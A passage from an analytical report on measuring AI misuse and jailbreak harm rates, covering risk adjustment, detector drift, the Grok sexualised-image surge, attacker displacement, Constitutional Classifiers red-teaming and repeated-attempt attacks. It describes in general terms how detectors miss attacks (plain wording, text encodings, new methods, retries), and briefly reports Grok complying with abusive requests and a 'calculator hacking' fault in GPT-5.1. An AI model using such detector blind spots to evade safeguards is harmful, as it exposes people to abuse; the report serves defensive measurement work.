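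[a + s(1 − a)] / [a₀ + s(1 − a₀)]

When s is much larger than the attack success rates, this is close to 1 and causes little error. When s is zero, it equals a / a₀, which is the decline that the ratio should detect. So a detector has to catch many more refused attacks than the number of attacks that succeed, though it doesn't have to catch every refused attack.

Some real detectors depend on the model's answer and others do not. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a monitor to discover new kinds of jailbreak, not to count attempts. It looks for harmful replies, separates the suspected jailbreak wording from the harmful question, and tries the wording on ten other harmful questions. It ignores any request whose reply was harmless, and the researchers say that it will miss unsuccessful attempts. It caught 95.9% of the attacks that had drawn harmful replies and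 81.5% of all attempts, which together imply that about 85% of the attempts had succeeded. The researchers had tested it on Mistral-7B, a small model that is easy to jailbreak. On the hypothetical system, where 1% of attacks succeed, it would tag about 1% of attacks. If it tagged no ordinary requests by mistake, the weaker-model month would have a ratio of 1.02.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much the reply affects monitors of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They took transcripts in which an agent did something harmful, copied each one up to a chosen step, and had the agent refuse at that step instead. The user's requests up to that step were the same in both versions. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies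 on most models. One such monitor flagged 94% of the originals. If a detector in the hypothetical system had those rates, the ratio would be between 2.26 and 2.30, so the damage would be slight.

Pramod and colleagues want a monitor not to flag conversations where the agent refuses, because nothing harmful happened. They therefore consider 28% too high, but it is too low for counting attacks, since the user asked for the same thing either way. Another of their monitors, which judges the overall intent of the whole conversation, gave refusals suspicion scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on nearly all models. They count this as a failure, but it would be useful for detecting attempts. A company with a good harm monitor shouldn't assume that it can also use it to measure the adversarial share.

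Treating refusals as the sign of an attack doesn't work either, because a detector that tags only refused prompts would class every successful attack as ordinary. The weaker model's ratio would still be 2.33, but the campaign month's ratio would be 2.43, so the adjustment would achieve nothing.

By comparison, a detector that reads only the request can be useful even if it misses half of all attacks, whether or not they succeed. The ratio for the weaker-model month is still 2.33, because the detector misses the same fraction before and after. In the campaign month, it counts only half the extra attacks, so the ratio is 1.40 instead of 1.0. That would be a false alarm, but a much smaller one than the unadjusted ratio gives.

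### Detectors go out of date

Even a detector that reads only requests becomes less reliable as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues measured this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the fraction of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, without any new human labels, cut missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This matched the results of retraining on correct labels.

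These results are old, and although the harmless requests came from real users of a public chatbot, the researchers simulated most of the attacks. They took 76 jailbreaks from a website where people voted for the ones that worked, drew ten a day, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and attached a harmful question to each. About 900 more attacks came from online forums. Votes are a plausible guide to what people were using, but the data can't be used to estimate how common attacks were. Each attack was also a single message, and the researchers assumed that the people writing them didn't know about the detector. Attackers trying to avoid a detector would probably make it obsolete faster.

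Drift of this size has little effect on the adjusted ratio. If the true adversarial share stays at 2% but the detector's miss rate rises from 0.2% to 5.5%, the measured share falls from 2.00% to 1.89%. The missed attacks are counted in the ordinary class, so the expected number of harms falls from 298 to about 288, and an unchanged system has a ratio of 1.04.

A new kind of attack is a much more serious problem. Piet and colleagues also tried two automated attack methods that were absent from their data, and the retrained detector caught only about a tenth of those attacks. If the extra 40,000 prompts in the campaign month were equally hard to detect, the detector would tag about 4,000 of them. The measured share would rise from 2% to 2.4% instead of 6%, and the ratio would be 2.06, so the chart would wrongly attribute the campaign's effect to the model.

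Changes in style can have the same effect, because many detectors respond more to how people ask than to what they ask for. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests of commercial detectors from early 2025 by researchers at CeSIA, an AI safety organisation. Some detectors flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed a plain question about making a bomb. With such a detector, the measured share would fall if attackers dropped the templates and asked directly for the same things. Another detector did well against elaborate attacks but caught none of those that used simple text encodings. General-purpose language models did better when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Newer detectors have probably improved, but a developer should check this on its own traffic.

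Replacing a detector can make an unchanged model look safer. Suppose the developer labeled the baseline month with the detector that misses half of all attacks, then bought one that misses none. The next month, the traffic and the model stay the same, but the measured share doubles from 1% to 2%. The expected number of harms rises from 298 to 396, and the ratio falls to 0.75. A manager would see a 25% improvement that came entirely from the new detector. The same switch would lower the weaker model's ratio from 2.33 to 1.75.

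### What an acceptable label needs

An acceptable label depends only on what the user sent, so a prompt gets the same label whether the model refuses it or complies. The Beam report shows that grading requests separately from replies is practical. Its evaluators grade each request for harmfulness and, in a separate step, grade each reply as answered, refused and so on. Pramod and colleagues' copied transcripts suggest a simple check. A developer could run its detector on pairs of conversations with the same request but different replies and see whether the labels differ.

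The label should also describe the user's first attempt at a given request, before the model has refused or partly answered it. Retries and escalation then count as consequences of that attempt. This loses some information, as relying only on intake assessments does in home care, and the label will miss attackers who start with innocent requests.

Finally, the same version of the detector must label both the baseline and the current month. A developer can freeze the detector, which is simple but means it will miss new attacks. Or the developer can update the detector, run the new version on the stored baseline traffic, and recompute the baseline rates from the new labels. Re-running is usually better, and it doesn't move the baseline in the way that can hide a decline, because the harms still come from the original period.

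Developers who freeze a detector need a way to tell when it is out of date. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of incoming prompts differs statistically from harmless traffic, instead of judging prompts one at a time. Such a test could show that the traffic includes something new that the detector doesn't recognise. It wouldn't count the attacks, and a news event or a new product feature might also trigger it.

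Re-running a detector requires the old conversations, which a company may have deleted to protect its users' privacy. The company could instead run both versions of the detector on the same traffic for a month and use the difference to correct the old baseline. But the correction would be accurate only if the old traffic contained the same kinds of attack as that month's traffic, and the company couldn't check this without the deleted conversations.

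## How attackers respond to the model, in number and in skill

Labelling each conversation by the user's first message keeps the model's replies in that conversation from affecting whether it counts as an attack. But what users have heard about the model can still affect the first message. Attackers may be drawn to a model with a reputation for weakness, and some may give up or go elsewhere if it is known for refusing.

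Suppose that in one month the hypothetical system's adversarial share rises from 2% to 6% and its attack success rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The 60,000 adversarial prompts produce 1,200 harmful outputs and the 940,000 ordinary requests produce 94, for a total of 1,294, or 4.34 times the baseline's 298. At the baseline rates, the same traffic would be expected to produce 694. Risk adjustment therefore attributes a factor of 2.33 (694 / 298) to the change in mix and the remaining factor of 1.86 (1,294 / 694) to the model.

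That split is fair if the extra attackers came for reasons unrelated to the success rate. If they came because the success rate had doubled, the system is responsible for the whole factor of 4.34. In an intermediate case, where the weakness drew half of the extra 40,000 prompts, the adversarial share would have reached 4% without it. The expected number is then 496, and the model's factor is 2.61. The monthly figures can't be used to tell which case applies, because the requests and the harms are the same in all of them.

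A model's reputation takes time to spread, and this delay makes the problem worse. Suppose the success rate doubles in March and the attackers arrive in April. March has 498 harms and a ratio of 1.67, and April has 1,294 harms and a ratio of 1.86. Someone comparing the two months would see harms rise 2.6-fold while the ratio barely changed, and would probably blame the attackers for the increase, even though the March model had attracted them.

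### The Grok images

There is little public evidence on whether weak safeguards attract attackers. The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. X users can reply to somebody's photo, mention Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which Grok posts publicly. Around New Year 2026, users made an enormous number of requests for it to undress women and, in some cases, children.

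Several groups counted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count everything Grok's account posted. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, counted sexualised images by the hour, and Wired published her figures in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026). Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, used an AI model to classify 20,000 of Grok's images for the European non-profit AI Forensics. AI Forensics repeated the measurement two weeks later for its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

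| Period | What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December 2025 | All images Grok posted on X | 311,762 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December–8 January | All images Grok posted on X | Over 4.4 million | Conger and colleagues |
| 7 January | Sexualised images per hour | Over 7,700 | Oh, in Wired |
| After X's limit of 9 January | Harmful images per hour | Over 1,500 | Oh, in Wired |
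| 25 December–1 January | Images showing people in minimal attire | 53% | Bouchaud |
| 13–14 January | Images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% | AI Forensics |

These are all counts of images, not requests, so the 14-fold rise could have come from more requests or from Grok complying more often. A rise in requests is more likely. Bouchaud's sample mostly covers the days before the surge, and about half of it already showed people in minimal attire. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of the images made during the surge were sexualised images of women, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated that 65% were sexualised images of anyone. The definitions differ too much for a close comparison, but these shares give no sign that Grok suddenly began complying far more often.

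*Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the research group CIR, counted 1,641 requests in one hour on 7 January. Oh's data show over 7,700 sexualised images an hour for that day, so CIR evidently missed most of the requests. CIR acknowledges that it had to search by keyword because its access to X was limited.

These prompts needed no skill. AI Forensics stresses that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to get around anything. The prompts count as adversarial only because X's own rules prohibited the results, including non-consensual nudity. The episode is therefore evidence about the number of attackers, but provides almost none about their ability.

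### Did the weakness bring the requests?

If weakness attracts attackers, the success rate should rise first and the number of attempts later. The Grok case fits this order. According to Deepfake Watch, The Midas Project, an oversight organisation, warned xAI in August 2025 that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited". The Quint searched X for nudification requests and traced the first recent one that Grok fulfilled to 17 December. It found more from 27 December and hundreds by 30 December, the day before the surge began.

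But if Grok's safeguards were already this weak in August, the crowd took more than four months to arrive, and other things changed just before it did. In late December, X launched a button for editing images. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues date the surge of interest to that post. Either event could have brought in people who had never thought about how strong Grok's safeguards were. The public replies probably helped too, since each one showed other users what to type. More than half of the requests CIR collected used similar or repeated wording.

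Comparing xAI with other providers could help here, because a fashion that started outside xAI should have reached other image tools too. CIR writes that ChatGPT and Nano Banana, Google's image tool, were "far less visibly abused at scale", and attributes this to their basic safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok over 24 hours, compared with an average of 79 at the five other leading sites for such images.

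Neither comparison shows whether the wave reached the other services, and only their providers could say. ChatGPT's images stay private unless somebody posts them, so people outside OpenAI would see little of any abuse. More importantly, both comparisons concern how many abusive images the other services produced, not how many people tried to make them. If ChatGPT had refused a hundred times as many of these requests in January as in November, outsiders would still have seen no sign of the increase.

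Suppose the hypothetical system's rivals did share this information, and their adversarial shares rose by half in the month when its own share tripled. An analyst might then assume that the system's share would have risen from 2% to 3% anyway. The expected number of harms would be 397 instead of 694, and the ratio would be 3.26 instead of 1.86. This would improve on taking all the traffic as given, but the companies would have to define adversarial prompts in the same way. The estimate would also be wrong if attackers were leaving the rivals for the weaker system, because the rivals' shares would then understate the wider trend in adversarial prompts.

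The last thing to look for is how attackers respond to a fix. If weakness drew them, they should leave once the model improves, while those who came for other reasons should keep trying for a while. On 9 January, X limited image requests to paying subscribers, and Oh's hourly count fell by about four-fifths. The paywall restricted who could ask but didn't change how Grok answered. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay, made 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, the count would have fallen from 7,700 images an hour to about 1,700. That's close to what Oh found, so the fall gives no reason to think that anyone who could still ask had lost interest.

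The share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, which probably reflects a change in how Grok answered. Conger and colleagues wrote that Grok by then mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People were therefore still making such requests, but nobody published how many. Other things also changed that week. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the British regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations, and users may have tired of the joke.

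The fix was also incomplete. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters ran dozens of prompts after X announced its new limits, and the core pattern of abuse remained. A clean test of whether attackers leave would require a fix that works and no change in who may use the service.

The Grok episode is decent evidence that a company can attract misuse through its own actions, but only weak evidence that poor robustness was the reason. The editing button, the public replies and the owner's post may have mattered as much as the missing safeguards. This distinction matters less for deciding whether to adjust, because all of those causes lay with the company or its owner. It would therefore be wrong to treat the extra requests as bad luck in xAI's case mix.

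If Grok granted most requests for abusive images in both mid-December and early January, its risk-adjusted ratio of observed to expected harm would have stayed near 1.0 while the number of these images rose into the millions, because the baseline was already terrible.

### Deterrence and displacement

When better safeguards do drive attackers away, some may give up and others may move to another company. Suppose companies A and B each run the hypothetical system and each have 298 harms a month. A then halves its attack success rate to 0.5%, while B changes nothing. Half of A's 20,000 adversarial prompts may stay with A, move to B or disappear. Each company still receives 980,000 ordinary requests.

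| What happens to half of A's attacks | Harms at A | Harms at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay at A | 198 | 298 | 496 |
| They move to B | 148 | 398 | 546 |
| They stop | 148 | 298 | 446 |

A's own figures are the same whether the attackers moved or stopped, so they don't show how much harm A prevented overall. If the attackers stopped, A's improvement prevented 150 harmful outputs. If they moved, it prevented 50, which is fewer than if they had stayed at A, because their new target has weaker safeguards. A's observed-to-expected ratio is also misleading, because it is worse when A's safeguards drive attackers away (0.75) than when the attackers stay (0.66).

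B's harms rise by a third when the attackers move, even though B changed nothing. This is one of the better arguments for adjusting, because another company's decision made B's case mix worse, and B's adjusted ratio would stay at 1.0. A critic could say that the attackers chose B because it was now the easier model to jailbreak, and that B could have improved its safeguards too. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether B should have to keep up with its rivals or only maintain its own past standard.

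Research on websites for sexual deepfakes suggests that displacement is common. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied two events. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down after losing a critical service provider.

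The researchers collected weekly posts from three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. For each site they built a synthetic control, an estimate of what activity in the deepfake sections would have been without the two events. They based it on the site's other pornography sections and fitted it to the months before the events. If the law and the closure had deterred people, deepfake activity should have fallen below the estimate. It stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, with sustained increases in posts and requests.

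Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved instead of shrinking. This is plausible, but the data don't follow individual users from the closed site to the others. On one of the three sites, the increase began before either event. Interest in AI deepfakes was also growing, which could have lifted the deepfake sections above other genres even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The result is much stronger evidence against deterrence than it is evidence that the same people moved. The researchers also found no sign that the sites were taking anything down, so the study tested the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself.

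They studied places where people share images, and moving between AI models could be easier or harder than moving between forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), an analysis of 282,154 posts about making such images on the message board 4chan, suggests that switching models is fairly easy. Grok accounts for 12.9% of the model mentions in those posts, Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers, for 11.7%, and other models for the remaining three-quarters or so. People who discuss this many alternatives could presumably switch quickly if one model started refusing, though mentioning a model doesn't mean using it. There seem to be no public counts of how many misusers change models when a developer tightens its safeguards.

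In Grok's case, some of the misuse may have moved from X to Grok's own website and app, which the restrictions on X didn't cover and which produced far more explicit images. Months later, the website still hosted sexualised deepfakes, which disappeared after inquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A harm rate computed only for Grok's account on X would have missed any users who moved to the website.

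Economists have better evidence on a similar question about car theft, namely when a precaution deters thieves and when it sends them to other cars. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, examined Lojack, a radio transmitter that owners hide in a car so that the police can find the car after a theft. Because thieves can't see which cars have one, a Lojack doesn't protect the car it's in from theft, but it makes stealing any car in the city riskier. Ayres and Levitt contrast it with visible precautions such as deadbolts, which may shift crime to people who don't have them.

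Car theft fell where Lojack became available. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, NBER's summary of the study, gives declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are before-and-after changes, so other causes may account for part of them.

A chatbot's refusal is more like a deadbolt than a Lojack, because the attacker learns within seconds that the model won't help and can paste the same prompt into a rival chatbot. By this reasoning, most of the attackers whom a stricter model drives away will move to another model. Hidden monitoring that leads to a ban days later is more like a Lojack, especially if several companies use it and attackers can't tell which. But it may deter jailbreakers much less than Lojack deterred car thieves, because a car thief risks prison, while most jailbreakers risk only losing an account, which they can often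 replace.

### New attack methods

Attackers can also get better while the model stays the same. Suppose the hypothetical system receives its usual 20,000 adversarial prompts, but half of them use a new method that succeeds 4.96% of the time. The other half still succeed 1% of the time. The prompts using the new method produce 496 harmful outputs, the other adversarial prompts produce 100 and ordinary requests produce 98, for a total of 694. The average attack success rate is 2.98% and the observed-to-expected ratio is 2.33, both the same as in the weaker-model month.

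Something like this happened to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. An earlier version had done well against people the company invited to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing found two kinds of attack that could get past that version. It was probably just as vulnerable in the first round of tests, but the testers hadn't yet found these attacks.

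Whether a model like this has become less robust depends on which attacks its developer tests it against. Robustness against a fixed set of attacks is the success rate on stored prompts that stay the same from month to month. It changes only when the model does, apart from chance. Robustness against current attackers is the success rate of whatever people are sending now, and it falls when they discover something. Running both the current model and the one before it on this month's attacks adds a useful comparison:

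| Attack success rate | Current model on baseline month's attacks | Current model on this month's attacks | Previous model on this month's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, same attackers | 2.98% | 2.98% | 1% |
| Same model, new attack method | 1% | 2.98% | 2.98% |

Only the middle column affects users, and it's the same in both cases. The outer columns show why it rose. A developer that keeps its old prompts and old models can fill in the whole table, so in principle it can tell whether the model got worse or the attackers got better.

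Each comparison is somewhat biased because attackers try variations on the model they are using and keep the ones that work. The baseline month's attacks suited the model of that time, so a newer model may withstand them only because nobody has adapted them to it. This month's attacks suit the current model, so the previous one will look stronger on them than it would if attackers had been working on it. OpenAI made a similar point about prompts written to jailbreak its older models. A developer could reduce the bias by having testers spend the same number of hours adapting the same method to each model, but this costs far more than rerunning stored prompts.

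### What success rate to expect from a new method

An analyst who notices the new method can give it its own class. Stratification would then show, without a baseline, that the old methods still succeed 1% of the time and the new one 4.96%. But the observed-to-expected ratio requires a baseline, and a new method, like the attack on Tay, has none. The simplest solution is to use the method's first month as its baseline. The expected number of harms is then 694, with 100 from the old methods, 496 from the new one and 98 from ordinary requests, so the ratio is 1.00 and no longer shows the problem.

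| Success rate expected of the new method | Expected harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the old rate for all attacks | 298 | 2.33 |
| 2%, if that were the average for rival models | 398 | 1.74 |
| 4.96%, the rate in its first month | 694 | 1.00 |

Using the first month also makes the ratio misleading in later months. If the developer ignores the new method, the ratio stays at 1.00 as long as the traffic doesn't change. If the developer fixes the weakness so that the new method succeeds only 1% of the time, harms return to 298 and the ratio falls to 0.43. The developer then appears to have cut harm by more than half, although the system is no safer than it was before the method appeared.

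The old rate of 1% has the opposite fault. It holds the developer to a standard the developer met only because nobody had found the weakness. That standard suits people who think developers should find such weaknesses before attackers do, but not people who want to know whether the model changed. The average rate for rival models is a reasonable compromise, and it's closer to the practice for hospitals, whose expected death rates come from other hospitals. If most models fail against the new method, it was probably hard to foresee, but if only one fails, its developer missed something the others caught. However, this comparison requires testing the method on rivals' models in the same month, and it won't reveal carelessness shared by the whole industry.

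Classes are also difficult to define, because attackers vary their prompts constantly and a determined analyst can describe almost any successful batch as a new method. A developer that creates classes after seeing which prompts succeeded can bring nearly any ratio back to 1.0. This is the same error as labelling requests by the model's replies, but in the choice of categories instead of individual labels. The developer could avoid it by defining new classes from the wording of requests alone, before looking at the harms.

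### Attackers who keep trying

Persistence can substitute for skill. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability a, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^K

At a = 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why published attack success rates are hard to compare. Researchers often count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, so a method that gets more attempts will look better even if each attempt is no more effective.

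They also tested the effect of persistence directly. In the main experiment, Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, complied with none of 50 harmful requests written in plain wording, with no jailbreak. They then asked for 100 replies to each request, using a common default setting for randomness. For half of the requests, another AI model judged at least one reply to be harmful. In a separate test on a different model, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after changes to the number of attempts and how the search was organised.

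The 50% figure is probably less alarming than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the more replies a grader judges, the more chances it has to make a mistake. If the grader scored all 100 replies to each request and wrongly called 0.7% of them harmful, those errors alone would produce a result of about 50%. A cruder grader, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, and some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The model is also old and the sample small. Still, repeated attempts raise the chance of success against any model that sometimes complies, so a low success rate per prompt offers little protection against an attacker who can automate the attempts.

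Persistence creates a problem for the adjusted ratio that counting conversations doesn't solve. Counting conversations correctly gave a ratio of 1.67 for the softer model, whose partial answers kept attackers going. But it would give the same ratio if the model hadn't changed and the 10,000 attackers sent four prompts each instead of two because somebody had shared a script that retries automatically. There would again be 498 harmful outputs. Counting prompts would give 1.0, which is correct for the script but was wrong for the softer model. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to find out why attackers kept going, for example by checking whether the extra prompts responded to anything the model had said.

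### Measuring a defence against people who adapt

Cunningham and colleagues used stored attacks to compare some designs, but stored attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so the researchers also recruited people to attack whole systems. These testers tried to find a single strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

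Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older system, or 0.0187 per thousand. In a newer design, which judges each reply together with the request that led to it, they found 2 in about 226,000, or 0.0089 per thousand. The counts are so small that chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally robust and each discovery were independent, a gap at least this large in the new design's favour would occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

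Testers also needed more time to break the newer design. They found four attacks on the older system that worked on all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such attack on the newer design, and it took 100 hours. A two-stage version that uses less compute had about the same rate of vulnerabilities as the newer design, at 5 in 569,000 queries, and no tester in the bounty programme found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the programme did find strategies that worked across the questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

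These discovery rates also suggest that the number of attackers affects their skill. At 0.0187 discoveries per thousand queries, 20,000 adversarial prompts a month would reveal a serious new vulnerability about once every three months, and the 60,000 prompts of the campaign month would reveal about one. Ordinary attackers are surely less skilled than Anthropic's testers, so the real rates would be lower, but more attempts should still lead to more discoveries.

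A campaign that starts for reasons outside the developer's control could therefore produce the method that makes later attacks succeed. The adjustment would keep the campaign's attacks from counting against the developer in the month they happened. But the adjusted ratio would rise in the following months as people copied the method, even if the campaign had ended and the model had not changed.

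## Which figure serves which decision

People disagree about adjusting partly because they want the figure for different purposes. An engineer testing a new model needs to know whether it handles the same requests worse than the old one did. A regulator enforcing a limit on harm needs to know how much harm occurred, whoever caused it. The engineer can therefore use the adjusted rate and the regulator the unadjusted one without contradicting each other.

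| Decision | Figures to use | Error from the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new model version have a fault? | Replay before release, then rates by class | The crude rate can fall when a weaker model ships in a quiet month |
| How should staff respond to a live campaign? | Number of harms and adversarial share | The adjusted ratio stays at 1.0 while harms more than double |
| Does a promised limit on harm still hold? | Crude rate for the limit, rates by class for the assumptions behind it | A ratio of 1.0 can accompany a broken promise |
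| Which developer's system is safer? | Rates by class, or rates recalculated for a common mix | The crude rate favours whoever has the fewest attackers |

Hospital practice supports the advice on new models and on comparing developers. The choice of figure for campaigns and promised limits is based mainly on the arithmetic, and no obvious published practice supports it.

### Finding a fault in a new model

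Before release, the most direct test is to replay stored requests on both the old and new models. But a random sample of 100,000 requests to the hypothetical system would include only about 2,000 adversarial ones. If the attack success rate has risen from 1% to 1.3%, the old model will produce about 20 harmful outputs on those prompts and the new one about 26, a difference that could easily be chance. With 50,000 adversarial prompts, the counts would be about 500 and 650, and the difference would almost certainly not be chance. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample like this to find rare failures and then correcting for the skew. In this case, the correction is to weight the attack success rate by the real adversarial share of 2%.

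Replay is better at catching large changes than small ones. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as it was under the previous model. Replay did better in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. But it came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and someone looking for a fault mostly cares about large changes.

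After release, the developer should track the attack success rate and the ordinary harm rate separately. If it had relied on the crude rate, it would have kept the weaker model that was released just as attackers lost interest, and it might have withdrawn a sound model during the month of the campaign.

None of these rates will reveal a fault that nobody has thought to count. Finding one requires reading the replies. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release, though they had only this one new fault to test the audit on.

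### Responding to a live campaign

During an attack campaign, staff need to know how much harm is occurring and which accounts are causing it. The adjusted ratio can't help them, because if the attacks succeed at the usual rate, it stays at 1.0 however large the campaign grows.

The adversarial share gives the earliest warning. In a normal month the hypothetical system receives about 28 adversarial prompts an hour, and in the campaign month about 83. If prompts arrived independently, the normal hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 5, so the jump would be obvious within an hour. Harmful outputs rise only from about 0.4 to 1 an hour, a change that takes roughly a day to notice. Real attacks come in bursts, so a usable alarm would need a wider margin, but the share would still reveal an attack sooner.

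This works only if the detector recognises the attacks. If the campaign uses a new method, users may complain before the detector flags it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in general, so the figure for abuse campaigns could be quite different.

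Any monthly figure comes too late for the gravest harms. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few jailbreak campaigns would meet the law's definition, but the developer has to find out quickly whether one does.

### Revising a promise about harm

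Developers sometimes justify a release with a safety case, a written argument that the system will keep harm within stated limits. If the limit is 500 harmful outputs per million requests, the crude rate shows whether the developer has kept to it. The adjusted ratio can be wrong in both directions:

| | Campaign month | Weaker model, few attacks | More attacks, higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
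| Adversarial share | 6% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 2.98% | 2% |
| Harms per million requests | 694 | 249 | 1,294 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| Largest share at which the limit holds | 4.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

In the campaign month, the developer exceeds the limit with a ratio of 1.0. In the quiet month, it stays within the limit with a ratio of 1.66, but only because few people attacked. The weaker model would exceed the limit if the adversarial share returned to its usual 2%. The developer should therefore revise the argument in the quiet month, before anyone can point to a breach, even though the crude rate does not show the need for a revision.

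The rates by class show which assumption failed and what would fix the problem. With a 6% share of adversarial prompts and a 2% success rate, the developer must cut the share to about 2%, cut the success rate to about 0.68%, or reduce both by smaller amounts. It might also have to admit that the original limit was too optimistic.

Tests that find no failures are weaker evidence for a limit than they seem. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 20,000 adversarial prompts a month, that would mean 20 harmful outputs. In the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly cautioned in September 2026 that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

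### Comparing developers in public

A customer choosing between two systems wants to know how each would handle the same requests. CMS's reason for adjusting hospital figures is that patients' outcomes won't improve if they choose a clinician on a measure that ignores how sick each clinician's existing patients were. CMS adds that adjustment matters more when payments depend on the scores.

The observed-to-expected ratio isn't ideal for comparing companies, because two companies running the same weak model get different ratios if their adversarial shares differ. Direct standardisation avoids this problem by applying each company's harm rate for each class of request to a common mix of requests. In the earlier example, the two companies had adversarial shares of 0.1% and 4%, and the second had halved its attack success rate to 0.5%. Their crude rates were 11.0 and 29.6 per 100,000. At a common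 adversarial share of 2%, their rates would be 29.8 and 19.8, so the company with the more robust system would have the lower rate.

The companies would need to use the same graders and the same definitions of harm and adversarial prompts. Even then, one service's attackers might be more skilled than the other's. The standardised rate also leaves out the benefit of bans that keep attackers away, so it compares how systems respond to requests, not how well companies protect the public.

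Counts of publicly reported incidents are a poor substitute. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that these counts depend on how often a system causes harm, how widely people use it and how readily they report problems. For self-driving cars, the researchers could check media reports against better data because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, but chatbot developers publish nothing as complete.

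An outside evaluator could instead give every company's model the same public requests. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Predictions from these conversations missed the later production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. When two models were compared, the one with the better predicted rate turned out to be better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All the models were OpenAI's, and WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, so the method might do worse for other companies. The method could reveal a large difference in safety, but it's too imprecise for a full ranking.

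### Separate charts for each class

Most of these decisions become easier if the developer separately charts the attack success rate, the harm rate on ordinary requests, and the adversarial share. Anyone with all three can calculate the crude rate, the adjusted ratio or a standardised rate.

Dividing harms into groups leaves a small count in each. The hypothetical system's 200 monthly harms from adversarial prompts are enough to show a 25% rise. But if the developer divides them by ten attack methods and five kinds of harm, each of the 50 groups averages only four harms a month and has about a 5% chance of reaching eight or more by luck. In a normal month, harms would therefore appear to have doubled in two or three groups. Waiting longer before judging each group would delay the warning, and merging similar groups would make it less specific. Replaying extra prompts from a small group can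 show whether the model has changed, but not how much harm users are suffering.

### Crude and adjusted charts together

Staff who want fewer charts can keep two cumulative sum charts, one crude and one adjusted. The combination of signals suggests where to look first:

| Crude chart | Adjusted chart | Likely explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No large change, or changes that cancel out | Rates by class |
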